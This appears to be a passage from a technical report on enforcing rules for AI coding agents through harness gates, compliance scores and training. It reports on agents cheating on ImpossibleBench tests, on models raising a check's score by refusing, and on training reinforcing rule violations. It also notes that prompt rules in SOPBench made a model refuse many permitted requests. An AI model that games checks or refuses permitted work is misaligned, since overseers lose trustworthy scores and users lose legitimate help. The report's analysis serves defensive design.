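| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

The warning gate helped five models, but the scores of the two Qwen models fell slightly. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that these two were already near their ceiling, which would explain why they didn't improve but not why they got worse. A block can disrupt a run that would have gone well, and the score also counts required steps, which a gate can't make the model take. The stricter gate made this worse by ending the run, so the model could no longer complete those steps. Three models scored lower with it than with no gate.

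The constraints came from a correct solution to each task, so the gate had much more information than a general prohibition provides. A gate for R1, for example, can reject a command but doesn't contain a correct sequence of calls for the whole task.

The training experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 simplified tasks and tested it on two kinds of procedure left out of training. Average compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803, and the share of correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to nine. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, C, and the rest from the answer and from similarity to the correct trace, so these gains don't show how much the compliance score contributed.

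### Training against an imperfect check

A weighted score suits a procedure with many steps, but it can let gains elsewhere make up for breaking a prohibition. If a task has 20 equally weighted constraints, breaking one lowers AgentLTL's reward by 0.025, while turning a wrong answer into a right one raises it by more than 0.2. If breaking a prohibition makes the right answer easier to find, training may reinforce the violation. A developer can avoid this by giving no reward to any run that breaks a hard rule.

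A check can also reward unwanted behaviour. Elkoussy and Perez had models answer questions about code and checked whether every name and file path in the answer had appeared in a tool's output. A refusal contains neither, so it passes. A stricter prompt raised the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the additional passing answers were refusals. The researchers didn't train on this check, but a model trained on it could raise its score by refusing to answer.

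Using one specification for both training and the gate keeps their rules from drifting apart, but it also means they share any mistakes. If the pattern for R2 matches `npm test` but not `yarn test`, training treats `yarn test` on a broken build as compliant. The model may then use it more often, and the gate will miss it every time. Any miss rate the team measured before training would then be too low.

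The same pressure exists within a single session, without any training. Feedback helps an agent pass the check, whether or not passing it means the work is right. In ImpossibleBench, letting agents submit several attempts and see which tests failed raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the rate of cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

A team that trains on a check should keep a second, independently written check for evaluation. If the score rises on the training check but not on the second one, the model is probably learning the training check's weaknesses. The exact gate should stay in place after training, because even a well-trained model can break a rule in a situation that training didn't cover.

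### Keeping an enforced rule in the prompt

Once the harness enforces a rule, a developer could delete it from the instruction file, which would shorten the prompt and may help the model follow the remaining rules. Hong and colleagues point out that the agent would then learn about the rule only from an error message. They kept all the rules in the prompt and left comparing prompts with and without the enforced rules to future work.

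Whether to also state an enforced rule in the prompt probably depends on how often the rule matters. If agents often try to compile, leaving R1 out of the prompt wastes a call in almost every session, but for a rule that rarely comes up, an informative error message is enough. In Claude Code, a deny rule for a whole tool needs no explanation in the prompt because it removes the tool from the model's context. A rule for one command leaves the shell available, so unless the prompt mentions the restriction, nothing in the context shows it until the harness blocks a call.

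The prompt can be worded differently from the deny rule. For R1, the prompt could be "Read the compile task's output to check for errors. The harness blocks `npm run compile`." This tells the model what to do, and the deny rule blocks the command if the model tries to run it anyway. If a rule is easy to over-apply, it may be better to enforce it only in the gate, since the rules in SOPBench's prompts made a model refuse many permitted requests.

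Two copies of a rule can also become inconsistent. If the team lifts the ban in the permission settings but leaves the sentence in the instruction file, the agent may keep avoiding a command that is now allowed. Storing both versions together, as ContextCov does with its checks and their source sentences, makes inconsistencies easier to find.

### Rules and judgment

The case for enforcement is strongest when a single violation would be serious. Hong and colleagues argue that a company deploying an agent needs to know whether it can rule out certain actions, even when someone is trying to manipulate the agent. A better model commits fewer violations on average, but that doesn't guarantee that none will occur. An exact gate can rule out the actions it covers, even if the model is changed or a summary of the agent's context omits the rule.

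One argument for relying on the model's judgment is that rules have exceptions their writers don't foresee. For example, if the background compile task has crashed, reading its output is useless, but a strict R1 still blocks the obvious way to check the code. R5 already requires the model to use judgment. OpenAI's October 2026 update to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, also relies on the model's judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

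People disagree about how far this should go. LPS-Bench, another safety benchmark, counts it as unsafe when an agent follows instructions too rigidly and ignores what the user meant. Hong and colleagues object that following explicit instructions may be better than guessing the intention when an agent updates medical records. Both positions can be right, because a wrong guess about a patient's medication can do much more harm than one about a variable name.

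The harness can also let the model request an exception to a ban without letting it approve one. When the compile task crashes, the model can notice the crash and explain why it needs `npm run compile`, and the harness can ask the user to approve one run. This works only if such requests are rare, since people who see many permission prompts tend to approve dangerous ones too.

As models improve, the best division may change for rules that need a judge, because a larger share of the judge's blocks are wrong when violations are rare. If a judge for R5 wrongly blocks 1% of compliant edits and misses 5% of violations, about 91% of its blocks are right when the model breaks the rule in 10% of edits, but only 49% when it does so in 1%. The team might then switch from blocking to warnings. R1's deny rule doesn't have this problem, because a model that follows the rule never triggers it.
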